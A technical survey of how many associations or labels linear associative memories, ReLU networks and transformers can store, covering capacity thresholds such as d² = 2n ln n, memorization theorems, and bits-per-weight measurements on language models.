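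Let the keys be v₁, …, vₙ and the targets u₁, …, uₙ, all with independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1/d, so that each vector has a length of about 1. The score of target j for key i is

s_ji = u_j·Wvᵢ

The memory retrieves every association if the matched score sᵢᵢ exceeds s_ji for every key i and every other target j. The capacity is the largest n for which some W typically achieves this.

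### One correct target among n

Each key imposes n − 1 inequalities on the weights, one for each competing target, whereas a binary label imposes only one. Each inequality is linear in the entries of W, because it requires the inner product of W with the matrix (uᵢ − u_j)vᵢᵀ to be positive. The memory is therefore a linear classifier with d² weights and n(n − 1) signed examples.

With d = 1,000, the weight matrix can store about 46,500 associations to leading order. If the signed examples were independent and symmetric about the origin, Wendel's formula would allow about 2d² of them, which means only about 1.4d associations, or 1,400 in this case. The correct number is much larger because all n − 1 inequalities for a key contain the same matched score, so raising that score helps satisfy all of them.

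Each target is the right answer for one key and a wrong answer for all the others, so the inequalities for different keys depend on each other. This makes the capacity harder to calculate than for binary labels, where each example's label is independent of the others.

### Where the threshold comes from

The simplest memory adds up the outer products of the pairs:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

This is Hopfield's rule applied to pairs of different vectors. When key i arrives, its own term contributes about 1 to the matched score. A competing score is a sum of about n terms of the form (u_j·u_k)(v_k·vᵢ). Each inner product has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, so each term's standard deviation is about 1/d and the sum's is about √n/d.

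The largest of n independent normal variables is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. The largest competing score is therefore about √(2n ln n)/d, and it reaches the matched score of 1 when

d² = 2n ln n

With d = 1,000 and n = 46,500, the competing scores have a standard deviation of 0.22, and the largest is about 4.6 times that. The natural measure of load is n ln n/d², which has a critical value of 1/2.

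The earlier formula for uneven labels gives the same result. Each combination of a key and a target counts as one example, labelled + if the two belong together. This makes n² examples for d² weights, with a fraction ε = 1/n of the labels positive. For small ε, a linear classifier with a bias can fit about 1/(2ε ln(1/ε)) examples per weight, so n²/d² = n/(2 ln n), or d² = 2n ln n. This argument is not a proof, because the examples are not independent. Each association carries log₂ n bits, so the matrix holds 0.72 bits per weight, which is the limit for very uneven labels.

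The outer-product memory does not reach this capacity, because its matched scores fluctuate as much as the competing ones. Among n keys, the lowest matched score is about 1 − √(2n ln n)/d. The largest competing score for that key is about √(2n ln n)/d, so the two are equal when d² = 8n ln n. With d = 1,000, this memory can hold about 13,200 associations without an error, less than a third of what the best matrix can hold.

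### Proving the constant 2

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, by Nicholas Barnfield, Juno Kim, Eshaan Nichani, Jason Lee and Yue Lu, proves that 2 is the exact constant. If d²/(n ln n) stays above 2, the probability that some matrix retrieves all n associations tends to 1, and if it stays below 2, that probability tends to 0. The matrix may depend on the keys and targets in any way, so the limit applies to every learning rule.

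The first half of the proof repairs the outer-product memory. When the ratio is above 2, only a vanishing fraction of keys fail or nearly fail in this memory. The construction reserves some of the coordinates and builds an outer-product memory from the rest. It then lists the keys whose matched score does not exceed the largest competing score by a fixed amount, and stores their associations again in the reserved coordinates, each with a weight that makes up its shortfall. The reserved coordinates are independent of the ones that determined the list, and they hold relatively few associations, so the repairs hardly interfere with one another.

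The reserved share of coordinates is 1/(ln n)^(1/8), which tends to zero slowly. For d = 1,000 and n = 46,500 it would be 74%, so the construction is useful for the proof but not as a practical memory.

The other half of the proof must rule out every weight matrix. It does this by finding nonnegative coefficients, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of the matrices (uᵢ − u_j)vᵢᵀ is zero. These coefficients, called a dual certificate, are the same kind of proof that linear programming gives when no hyperplane can separate a dataset.

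To find the coefficients, the proof fits one matrix to all the pairs by least squares. Let xᵢ be the fitted matrix's prediction of uᵢ from vᵢ. Least squares makes the errors uᵢ − xᵢ uncorrelated with the keys, so the sum of (uᵢ − xᵢ)vᵢᵀ over all pairs is zero. If xᵢ equaled some weighted average of competing targets for every key i, those weights would be the certificate.

Because n is much larger than d, the fit is poor, and xᵢ has a length of only about √(d/n). A target's component along xᵢ has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the average must lie d/√n standard deviations from the origin. Averaging targets with large components along xᵢ achieves this, provided that some components are large enough. The largest component among n random targets is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so suitable targets exist if d/√n < √(2 ln n), or equivalently d² < 2n ln n. The averages match only approximately,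 and the proof removes the remaining error by adjusting the coefficients slightly while keeping them positive.

An earlier version of the paper established the scale n ln n, but its upper and lower bounds did not match, and it left the constant as a conjecture. According to the paper's disclosure, ChatGPT 5.5 and 5.6 then helped sharpen the constant in both bounds to 2.

### Giving each key its own competitors

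Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, independently arrived at the same constant by extending Gardner's calculation from weight vectors to matrices. The shared targets make even the average volume of solutions hard to calculate. They therefore introduced a decoupled model, in which every key has its own independent set of n − 1 competitors. A fixed matrix then gets each key right with probability 1/n, independently of the others, so the average volume is n⁻ⁿ = e^(−n ln n). Comparing the exponent with the d² adjustable weights already suggests that n ln n/d² is the right load.

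For the typical volume, they use the replica method with a single overlap q between two random solutions. They expect this assumption to be exact because the solution set is convex. With α = n ln n/d², the log-volume divided by d² is the smallest value, as q varies, of

½[ln(1−q) + q/(1−q)] + αg(q)

The first term is the same as for Gardner's sphere. The function g(q) is the average log-probability that a random solution for the other keys also gets a new key right, divided by ln n. When q is close to 1, solutions share nearly all of each score and differ only in a part with variance 1 − q. This part has to raise the matched score by about √(2 ln n) to exceed the largest competitor. The log-probability of this is about −ln n/(1−q), so g(q) is about −1/(1−q). The whole expression is then close to (½ − α)/(1−q), which changes sign at α = 1/2.

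The calculation also shows how the best matrix outperforms the outer-product memory. The best matrix leaves the competing scores normally distributed and raises every matched score to just above the largest competing score. The outer-product memory also raises the matched scores, but they vary widely, so their average has to be twice as high for every key to be retrieved correctly.

When trained with the same loss, both models had nearly identical curves of accuracy against load. The singular values of their learned matrices and the distributions of their scores were also similar. The capacity does not depend on the embeddings having uncorrelated coordinates, because W can absorb any invertible linear change of the keys or targets.

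### Matrices of limited rank

If a network computes W as a product of two matrices with m hidden units between them, W has rank at most m. Giorlandino and colleagues find that the critical load is then E/2, where E is the share of the sum of a random Gaussian matrix's squared singular values that comes from the m largest. E depends on the rank fraction m/d.

| Rank fraction m/d | Share E | Critical n ln n/d² |
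|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The paper gives 0.46 for a rank fraction of 0.5, but its formula yields 0.447. A matrix of rank d/4 has 44% of the degrees of freedom of a full-rank matrix but 62% of the capacity.

Comparing the matched scores with the largest competing scores, each summed over all keys, explains the formula. Let C be the outer-product memory, and let ‖W‖² be the sum of the squared entries of W. The matched scores add up to the inner product of W and C. The squared entries of C add up to about n, so if W has rank m, this inner product is at most about ‖W‖√(nE). The largest competing scores add up to about n√(2 ln n)‖W‖/d. The matched total must exceed the competing total, which requires n ln n/d² < E/2.

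Since W may depend on the data, a proof must bound the competing scores for all matrices of rank m at once. Giorlandino and colleagues do this for the decoupled model, where the competitors of different keys are independent. To show that solutions exist at lower loads, they keep only the largest singular values of the outer-product memory and then apply the sparse repair, which works for both models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 generated the first version of this proof, and the researchers verified and revised it.

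| Statement | Shared competitors | Separate competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Full rank: solutions exist below 1/2 | Proved | Proved |
| Full rank: no solutions above 1/2 | Proved | Proved |
| Limited rank: solutions exist below E/2 | Proved | Proved |
| Limited rank: no solutions above E/2 | Open between E/2 and 1/2 | Proved |

The dual certificate cannot settle the open case because it rules out every matrix at once, so it works only at loads where even a full-rank matrix fails.

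### Slow convergence

In simulations, the memories store noticeably more than the formula predicts. Giorlandino and colleagues measured the critical load for dimensions d up to 512 with shared competitors and up to 128 with separate ones. The load falls toward 1/2 so slowly as d grows that they had to extrapolate, assuming an error proportional to 1/ln d. The extrapolated load for shared competitors was 0.50 ± 0.01.

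*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* conjectures a more precise threshold:

d² ≈ n(2 ln n − 3 ln ln n)

This comes from a simplified model that replaces the n² products of keys and targets with independent Gaussian vectors. In simulations, the fitted coefficient of ln ln n was −2.97. Ignoring smaller terms, the formula gives about 67,000 associations for d = 1,000 instead of 46,500.

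The correction has two causes. First, the largest of n normal variables is somewhat below √(2 ln n) standard deviations unless n is astronomically large. For n = 46,500 it averages about 4.2, not 4.6. Second, the matrix can raise a target partway and push its highest competitors, roughly a dozen in this example, down to meet it, which takes a smaller total change than raising the target all the way to the level of the largest competitor. This saving accounts for two thirds of the ln ln n term.

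### Beating an average instead of the maximum

The logarithm appears because each correct target must score higher than its highest-scoring alternative. If n/d² stays fixed as n and d grow, no matrix can achieve this for all keys, but the correct targets may still rank near the top. This can be enough if later layers of a network narrow down the candidates.

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* therefore studies a weaker requirement, the tail-average margin, under which the matched score must exceed the average of the top fraction r of competing scores. A target that meets this requirement ranks within the top fraction r. The tail-average requirement defines a convex set of matrices, whereas requiring that rank directly does not.

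The competing scores are approximately normal, so the average of their top fraction r is κ_r standard deviations above zero, where

κ_r = G(t_r)/r

Here G is the standard normal density, and t_r is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability r. For r = 0.1, t_r is 1.28 and κ_r is 1.755. Each key's matched score must now exceed an almost fixed level, much as a perceptron's examples must exceed a margin. The memory behaves like a spherical perceptron with d² weights and n examples, and its capacity α_c(r), measured as n/d², equals Gardner's α_c(κ) at margin κ = κ_r.

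| Fraction r | Effective margin κ_r | Capacity n/d² | Associations for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 0 | 2 | 2,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 658,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.755 | 0.246 | 246,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.123 | 123,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 0.081 | 81,000 |

As r approaches 1, a target only has to score higher than the average of all its competitors. That average is close to zero, so the matched score only has to be positive, which amounts to fitting one binary label per key. The capacity therefore approaches Cover's value of 2.

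At the other extreme, r = 1/n leaves only the strongest competitor, and the effective margin κ is about √(2 ln n). Gardner's capacity falls as 1/κ² for large margins, so n/d² is about 1/(2 ln n), which is also the threshold for exact retrieval. But the theorem covers only a fixed r between 0 and 1, and the paper leaves open what happens when r shrinks as n grows.

The theorem describes a memory trained with a smoothed version of the requirement and a penalty on large weights that tends to zero. Below α_c(r), the average loss tends to zero, so the fraction of keys that fail the requirement also tends to zero. Above α_c(r), the average loss stays positive. Unlike the result for exact retrieval, this theorem does not guarantee that every key succeeds.

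The trained memory does better than the top fraction r. At n/d² = 0.28 and r = 0.15, the theory predicts that essentially every target ranks in the top 5.4% of its candidates, and simulations with d = 600 closely matched this prediction. In the outer-product memory at the same load, about 40% of the targets would rank below the top 5.4%.

### The token perceptron

A memory can also store associations without comparing targets. Bocchi and colleagues study this case in their token perceptron, a model with a separate d × d matrix for each of the N token positions. Its output is proportional to W₁x₁ + … + W_N x_N. As N grows with d fixed, the model can store about 2d²N random associations at zero margin, or two for each of its d²N weights. With d = 10 and N = 1,000, that is 200,000 associations.

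This capacity is so large because the output only needs a positive component along its label, which is a random direction, so it can point almost 90 degrees away from the label. About half of all possible labels would meet this condition for any given output, so the output does not identify its label, whereas the output of a linear associative memory has to single out one target among n.

Bocchi and colleagues use the replica method, but Wendel's formula also gives the result at zero margin. Each association imposes one linear inequality on the d²N weights, and a random label direction has the same distribution when reversed, so the formula holds for any N, including a single matrix. With d = 1,000, one matrix could satisfy the inequalities for about two million pairs, the same as in the limit of r close to 1.

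They also consider a stricter requirement, that the output lie within a given angle of the label. At 45 degrees, the capacity falls from 2d²N to 2dN. As the angle shrinks to zero, it approaches d²N/(d − ½), because each association then imposes d − 1 equations and one inequality. With d = 100, these capacities are 20,000N, 200N and about 100N. Simulations with N = 1,000 and up to four dimensions agreed with the formulas.

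## How many examples real networks can fit

With the best possible weights, a linear classifier has a capacity of 2 on random data, and a wide tree of ReLU units has a capacity of 2.65. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues noted in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that no theoretical estimate of capacity yet covered modern multilayer transformers. For larger networks, researchers have instead proved worst-case theorems, trained networks on ever larger datasets until the networks could no longer fit them, and measured how many bits of random data a trained network retains.

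### Any labels with about √n weights

In 1988 Eric Baum proved that one hidden layer of about n/d sign units can fit any labeling of n points in general position, a result that Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020) restate in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*. One construction divides the points with the less common label, of which there are at most n/2, into groups of d. Each group lies on a hyperplane that misses all the other points. Two hidden units with parallel boundaries, one just on each side of this hyperplane, detect the group. The network has n/d units with d weights each, or about n weights in total.

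Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that about √n weights can be enough to fit n examples, not counting the d weights that read the input. If every two points are at least some distance δ apart, there is a ReLU network with 12 units per layer that fits the dataset, whatever the labels are. The number of layers is proportional to √(n log n) and depends only weakly on δ.

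The network packs many labels into one weight. Its first layer projects the points onto a line, scaled so that any two land at least 2 apart. The proof sorts the projected points and divides them into groups. A million points make 1,000 groups of 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each group has two very long integers, one listing the rounded positions of its points and the other listing their labels in the same order. Given an input, the network finds the right group and retrieves its two integers. It then reads through the positions until one matches the input and outputs the corresponding label.

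Reading a bit takes only a few ReLU units. Comparing a binary number between 0 and 1 with ½ gives its first bit, and doubling the number and dropping the whole part brings the next bit to the front. The network repeats a similar operation layer after layer, so it has to be very deep. With only L layers, it needs about n/L weights, so a ten-layer network still needs about n/10.

Both results are optimal up to logarithmic factors, because the VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most proportional to the square of its number of weights. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that without a condition on the distance between the points, some datasets require at least (n − 1)/2 weights.

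A transformer must also tell whole sequences apart, since the same token may need different labels in different contexts. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that about √n weights are still enough to give each of n sequences one label. Their network computes a number from each token and averages these numbers in a single attention layer, which gives every sequence its own identifying number. Layers like those of Vardi and colleagues then turn this number into a label. Sequence length hardly affects the number of weights needed, because the same weights process every token. If each of the ℓ tokens in a sequence needs its own label, about √(nℓ) weights suffice.

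### The precision this requires

By the counting bound, the weights must contain at least as many bits as the labels. The theorem can still fit a million labels with a few thousand weights because its weights are extremely precise. With 1,000 weights, each would need at least 1,000 bits.

Vardi and colleagues show that about n/B weights of B bits are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, for any B up to √n. Using more than √n bits per weight does not reduce the number of weights further. Kajitsuka and Sato likewise use about √n bits per weight, for a total of about n bits. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025), on networks that must also be correct near each training point, reuses the theorem in a construction with equally long weights. Ordinary training stores each weight in 16 or 32 bits. At 16 bits, a million random binary labels require at least 62,500 weights, compared with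 about 500,000 for a linear classifier at capacity.

These theorems do not give a number of examples per weight to compare with the linear classifier's 2. In the proportional regime, √(n log n) is negligible next to d, so the network of Vardi and colleagues has d weights to leading order and can fit αd separated examples for every α. Its capacity is therefore infinite by Cover's measure of load. To fit more examples, the network needs more layers and more precise weights, whereas a linear classifier has a capacity of 2 even with unlimited precision. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether standard training can find weights that fit the examples.

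### The largest dataset that training fits

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and coauthors gave random labels to training images and found that standard image networks could still fit them. The networks had many more weights than there were images, so the experiment showed that the number of images was below the limit but did not determine the limit itself.

In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) looked for the largest number of examples a network could fit perfectly. They trained a network on a small random sample, and if it classified every example correctly, they started again with new weights and a larger sample. They stopped when the network failed and three further attempts also failed. To make sure training had not ended too early, they checked that the loss had stopped falling and that no small change of the weights would clearly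 lower it. Most of the experiments used a collection of 20 million synthetic images in ten classes.

With random labels, the number of examples the networks could fit grew in proportion to the number of weights but was far smaller. A convolutional network with 8-bit weights, for instance, fitted about one randomly labeled image for every four weights, an eighth of Cover's limit of two examples per weight. But each label came from ten classes, so it carried log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits instead of the 1 bit in Cover's two-class problem. The network therefore stored about 0.83 bits per weight.

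Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, fitted more examples per weight than fully connected networks or vision transformers, even when the labels were random. Adding layers was more efficient than widening existing ones. Both convolutional and fully connected networks fitted more examples when Gaussian noise replaced the images, perhaps because noise vectors in high dimensions lie far apart.

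Convolutional networks could fit more correctly labeled images than they had weights, as expected when labels depend on the inputs. Networks whose limit rose more when correct labels replaced random ones had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from a small batch of examples at a time, fitted more correctly labeled images than gradient descent on the full dataset, but it had no such advantage with random labels.

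This experiment matches the definition of capacity more closely than any other on trained networks, because it requires a perfect fit to random labels. But it gives only a lower bound on what the network could fit, because training may fail to find a solution that exists.

The size of this gap varies. Annesi and colleagues' trees of ReLU units stopped fitting random labels clearly below their calculated capacity. Giorlandino and colleagues trained linear memories as products of two matrices. This makes the problem nonconvex, but a standard gradient method still reached the predicted thresholds, including d² = 2n ln n at full rank.

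Training also becomes much slower near the limit. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on random labels and found that the number of passes needed through the data depended almost entirely on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the dataset filled. The number of passes was about 12e^(11f), which is roughly 37 at 10% of capacity and 3,100 at 50%. Their measurements end at 51%. In an experiment with a fixed training budget, slow learning can therefore look like a lack of capacity.

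Earlier training can also speed up memorization. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on one set of random binary sequences and then switched to another. Accuracy fell to chance, but the networks learned the new sequences faster than the first. The largest one-layer network, with 57 million weights, could learn some new sequences from a single presentation. This does not show that its capacity had grown, because it had forgotten the first set.

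### Two bits per weight

Converting examples to bits lets us compare tasks with different numbers of classes. By Cover's count, exactly half of the 2^(2d) labelings of n = 2d points are separable, so a linear classifier can produce 2^(2d−1) of them. Specifying one takes 2d − 1 bits, or 2 − 1/d bits for each of the d weights, which approaches 2 as d grows.

Someone who knows the inputs and the weights can thus recover almost 2d labels chosen by coin toss. The number 2 measures how much information the weights contain about the labels, not the number of digits in each weight.

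### Measurements on language models

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the same quantity for facts. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained language models on short biographies of them. Each person's attributes, excluding the name, contain about 47.6 bits. With ten million people and 160 million possible names, each name adds about 4 bits, so the dataset contains about 516 million bits. They used the probabilities that a model assigned to the correct names and attributes to calculate how many of these bits it must have stored.

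When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million weights reached a peak of 2 to 2.3 bits per weight. Storing the facts about the ten million people would therefore take about 258 million weights. With 100 appearances, the peak fell to about 1 bit per weight. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. After further training, the models could also answer questions about the facts, so they had memorized more than sentences.

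Morris and colleagues used sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each sequence contains 704 bits. A trained model assigns a probability to each token, and these probabilities determine how short a code for the sequences could be. The amount stored in the model is the number of bits this code saves over one that does not use the model. The researchers increased the number of sequences until this amount stopped growing.

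In their main comparison, Morris and colleagues used models with between about 80,000 and 7 million weights. The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. The largest, with 6.86 million weights, stored about 25 million bits at 16-bit precision, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Morris and colleagues note that these figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best weights.

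Other designs give lower values. Nguyen and colleagues estimate 0.5 to 1 bit per weight, counting all 100 bits of a sequence once the network predicts 90% of them correctly. This overstates the information in a sequence with 10 wrong bits, which is only about 53 bits, but they also leave out sequences below 90%. Song and Ye use the method of Morris and colleagues with one random label per short sequence and find about 0.785 bits per weight.

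| Random data | What counts as stored | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 1,000 presentations per fact | Information about names and attributes | 2 to 2.3 |
| Biographies, 100 presentations per fact | The same | about 1 |
| Sequences of random tokens | Information about every token | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| One random label per short sequence | Information about the label | 0.785 |
| Random binary sequences | Whole sequences at 90% accuracy | 0.5 to 1 |

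All these studies find that storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. They trained one-layer transformers on 45 to 49,920 random facts, tuned the training settings extensively and allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data. The smallest width that could store n facts without error grew only like log n, so the number of weights in the attention and feed-forward layers grew like (log n)².

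So few weights of fixed precision cannot hold n random facts when n is large, by the counting bound. Most of the information must be in the embedding table, which gives each entity its own trainable vector and grows with the dataset. The result is consistent with a linear law in the total number of weights. At a fixed width of 8, adding layers raised the number of facts less than proportionally, although the worst-case theorems use depth to save weights.

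### Comparing these values with Cover's 2

The comparison is at least between like quantities. Cover's number requires a perfect fit, whereas Morris and colleagues also count partial information, but both definitions give the same capacity for a linear classifier. When logistic regression is fitted to coin-toss labels, the best fit makes every label almost certain up to a load of 2, so it stores all n bits. The information per weight therefore reaches its maximum of 2 bits at capacity, then falls towards 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits, when there are many more examples than weights.

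The agreement between Cover's 2 examples per weight and the 2 bits per parameter measured by Allen-Zhu and Li is probably a coincidence. Their value halves when the model sees each fact a tenth as often, and experiments with other data and training give values from 0.5 to 3.8 bits. A general limit of 2 bits per parameter for language models would also contradict the measurements of Morris and colleagues, which are lower bounds above 2 bits.

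There is no theoretical reason to expect 2 either. Cover's count doesn't apply to a transformer, because the output isn't linear in the trained weights. Even among models that are linear in their weights, the value depends on the task. Recalling facts is closer to what a linear associative memory does than to binary classification, and that memory holds only 0.72 bits per weight in the limit of large d. The more precise formula gives about 1.07 in 1,000 dimensions.

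Morris and colleagues found that doubling the bits in each weight raised capacity by only 9%, and Allen-Zhu and Li could discard half of the bits with almost no loss. As in the linear classifier, the number of bits per weight evidently does not set the limit, at least above 8 bits. The networks in the √n theorems, by contrast, use nearly every bit.

The spread of the measurements also affects estimates of model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the size of closed language models from the facts they know, and cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight as the theoretical link between size and knowledge. For a given amount of stored information, that range leaves the number of weights uncertain by a factor of 2. A range of 0.5 to 4 bits would leave it uncertain by a factor of 8.

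### Attention layers trained on databases

It is less clear which parts of a transformer store the information. Nguyen and colleagues took a network that had forgotten its first set of sequences and restored only its old feed-forward layers. Its accuracy on the first set rose above chance, so these layers had stored at least part of the set. But attention layers can evidently store facts too, because models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained without feed-forward layers still reached nearly 2 bits per weight after 1,000 presentations.

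Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, studied such layers in isolation. He generated 548 random databases of up to 200 facts each. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Astrid", "born in" and "Singapore". He then trained small attention layers, with embeddings of at most six dimensions, on these databases, testing 3,947 combinations of layer and database.

Wong measures the size of a database by its rank instead of its number of facts. Wong represents the database as a three-dimensional table with a 1 for every true combination of subject, relation and object. The table's rank is the smallest number of simple product tables that add up to it, so regularities in the facts can make the rank smaller than the number of facts. An attention layer produces a similar table of scores. Wong estimates that the rank of this table is at least the embedding dimension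 plus the number of attention heads times the width of their value vectors.

When the highest score determined the answer, layers with an estimated rank of at most 10 could store databases with a rank bound of 80. They stored less when Wong required the correct answer to have a minimum probability. With a minimum of 75%, a layer could store databases of about three to four times its own rank, and with 95% only one to two times. At 99%, training failed even for databases of lower rank than the layer. A larger margin reduces the capacity of a perceptron in much the same way.

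A score matrix of low rank can store many answers if the correct one only needs the highest score. For example, suppose n vectors of length 1 are equally spaced around a circle. Each vector has a larger inner product with itself than with any other, so a score matrix of rank 2 can single out n different answers. But the best score exceeds the next by only about 0.003 when n = 80 and 0.00002 when n = 1,000. Storing many answers this way again requires high precision, and making the correct answer probable requires multiplying the scores by a large number.

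Wong's results do not convert into examples per weight, because rank does not depend only on the number of weights. Between two layers with the same number of weights, the one with wider value vectors and narrower query and key vectors has a higher estimated rank. In the experiments, such layers also stored the databases more accurately.
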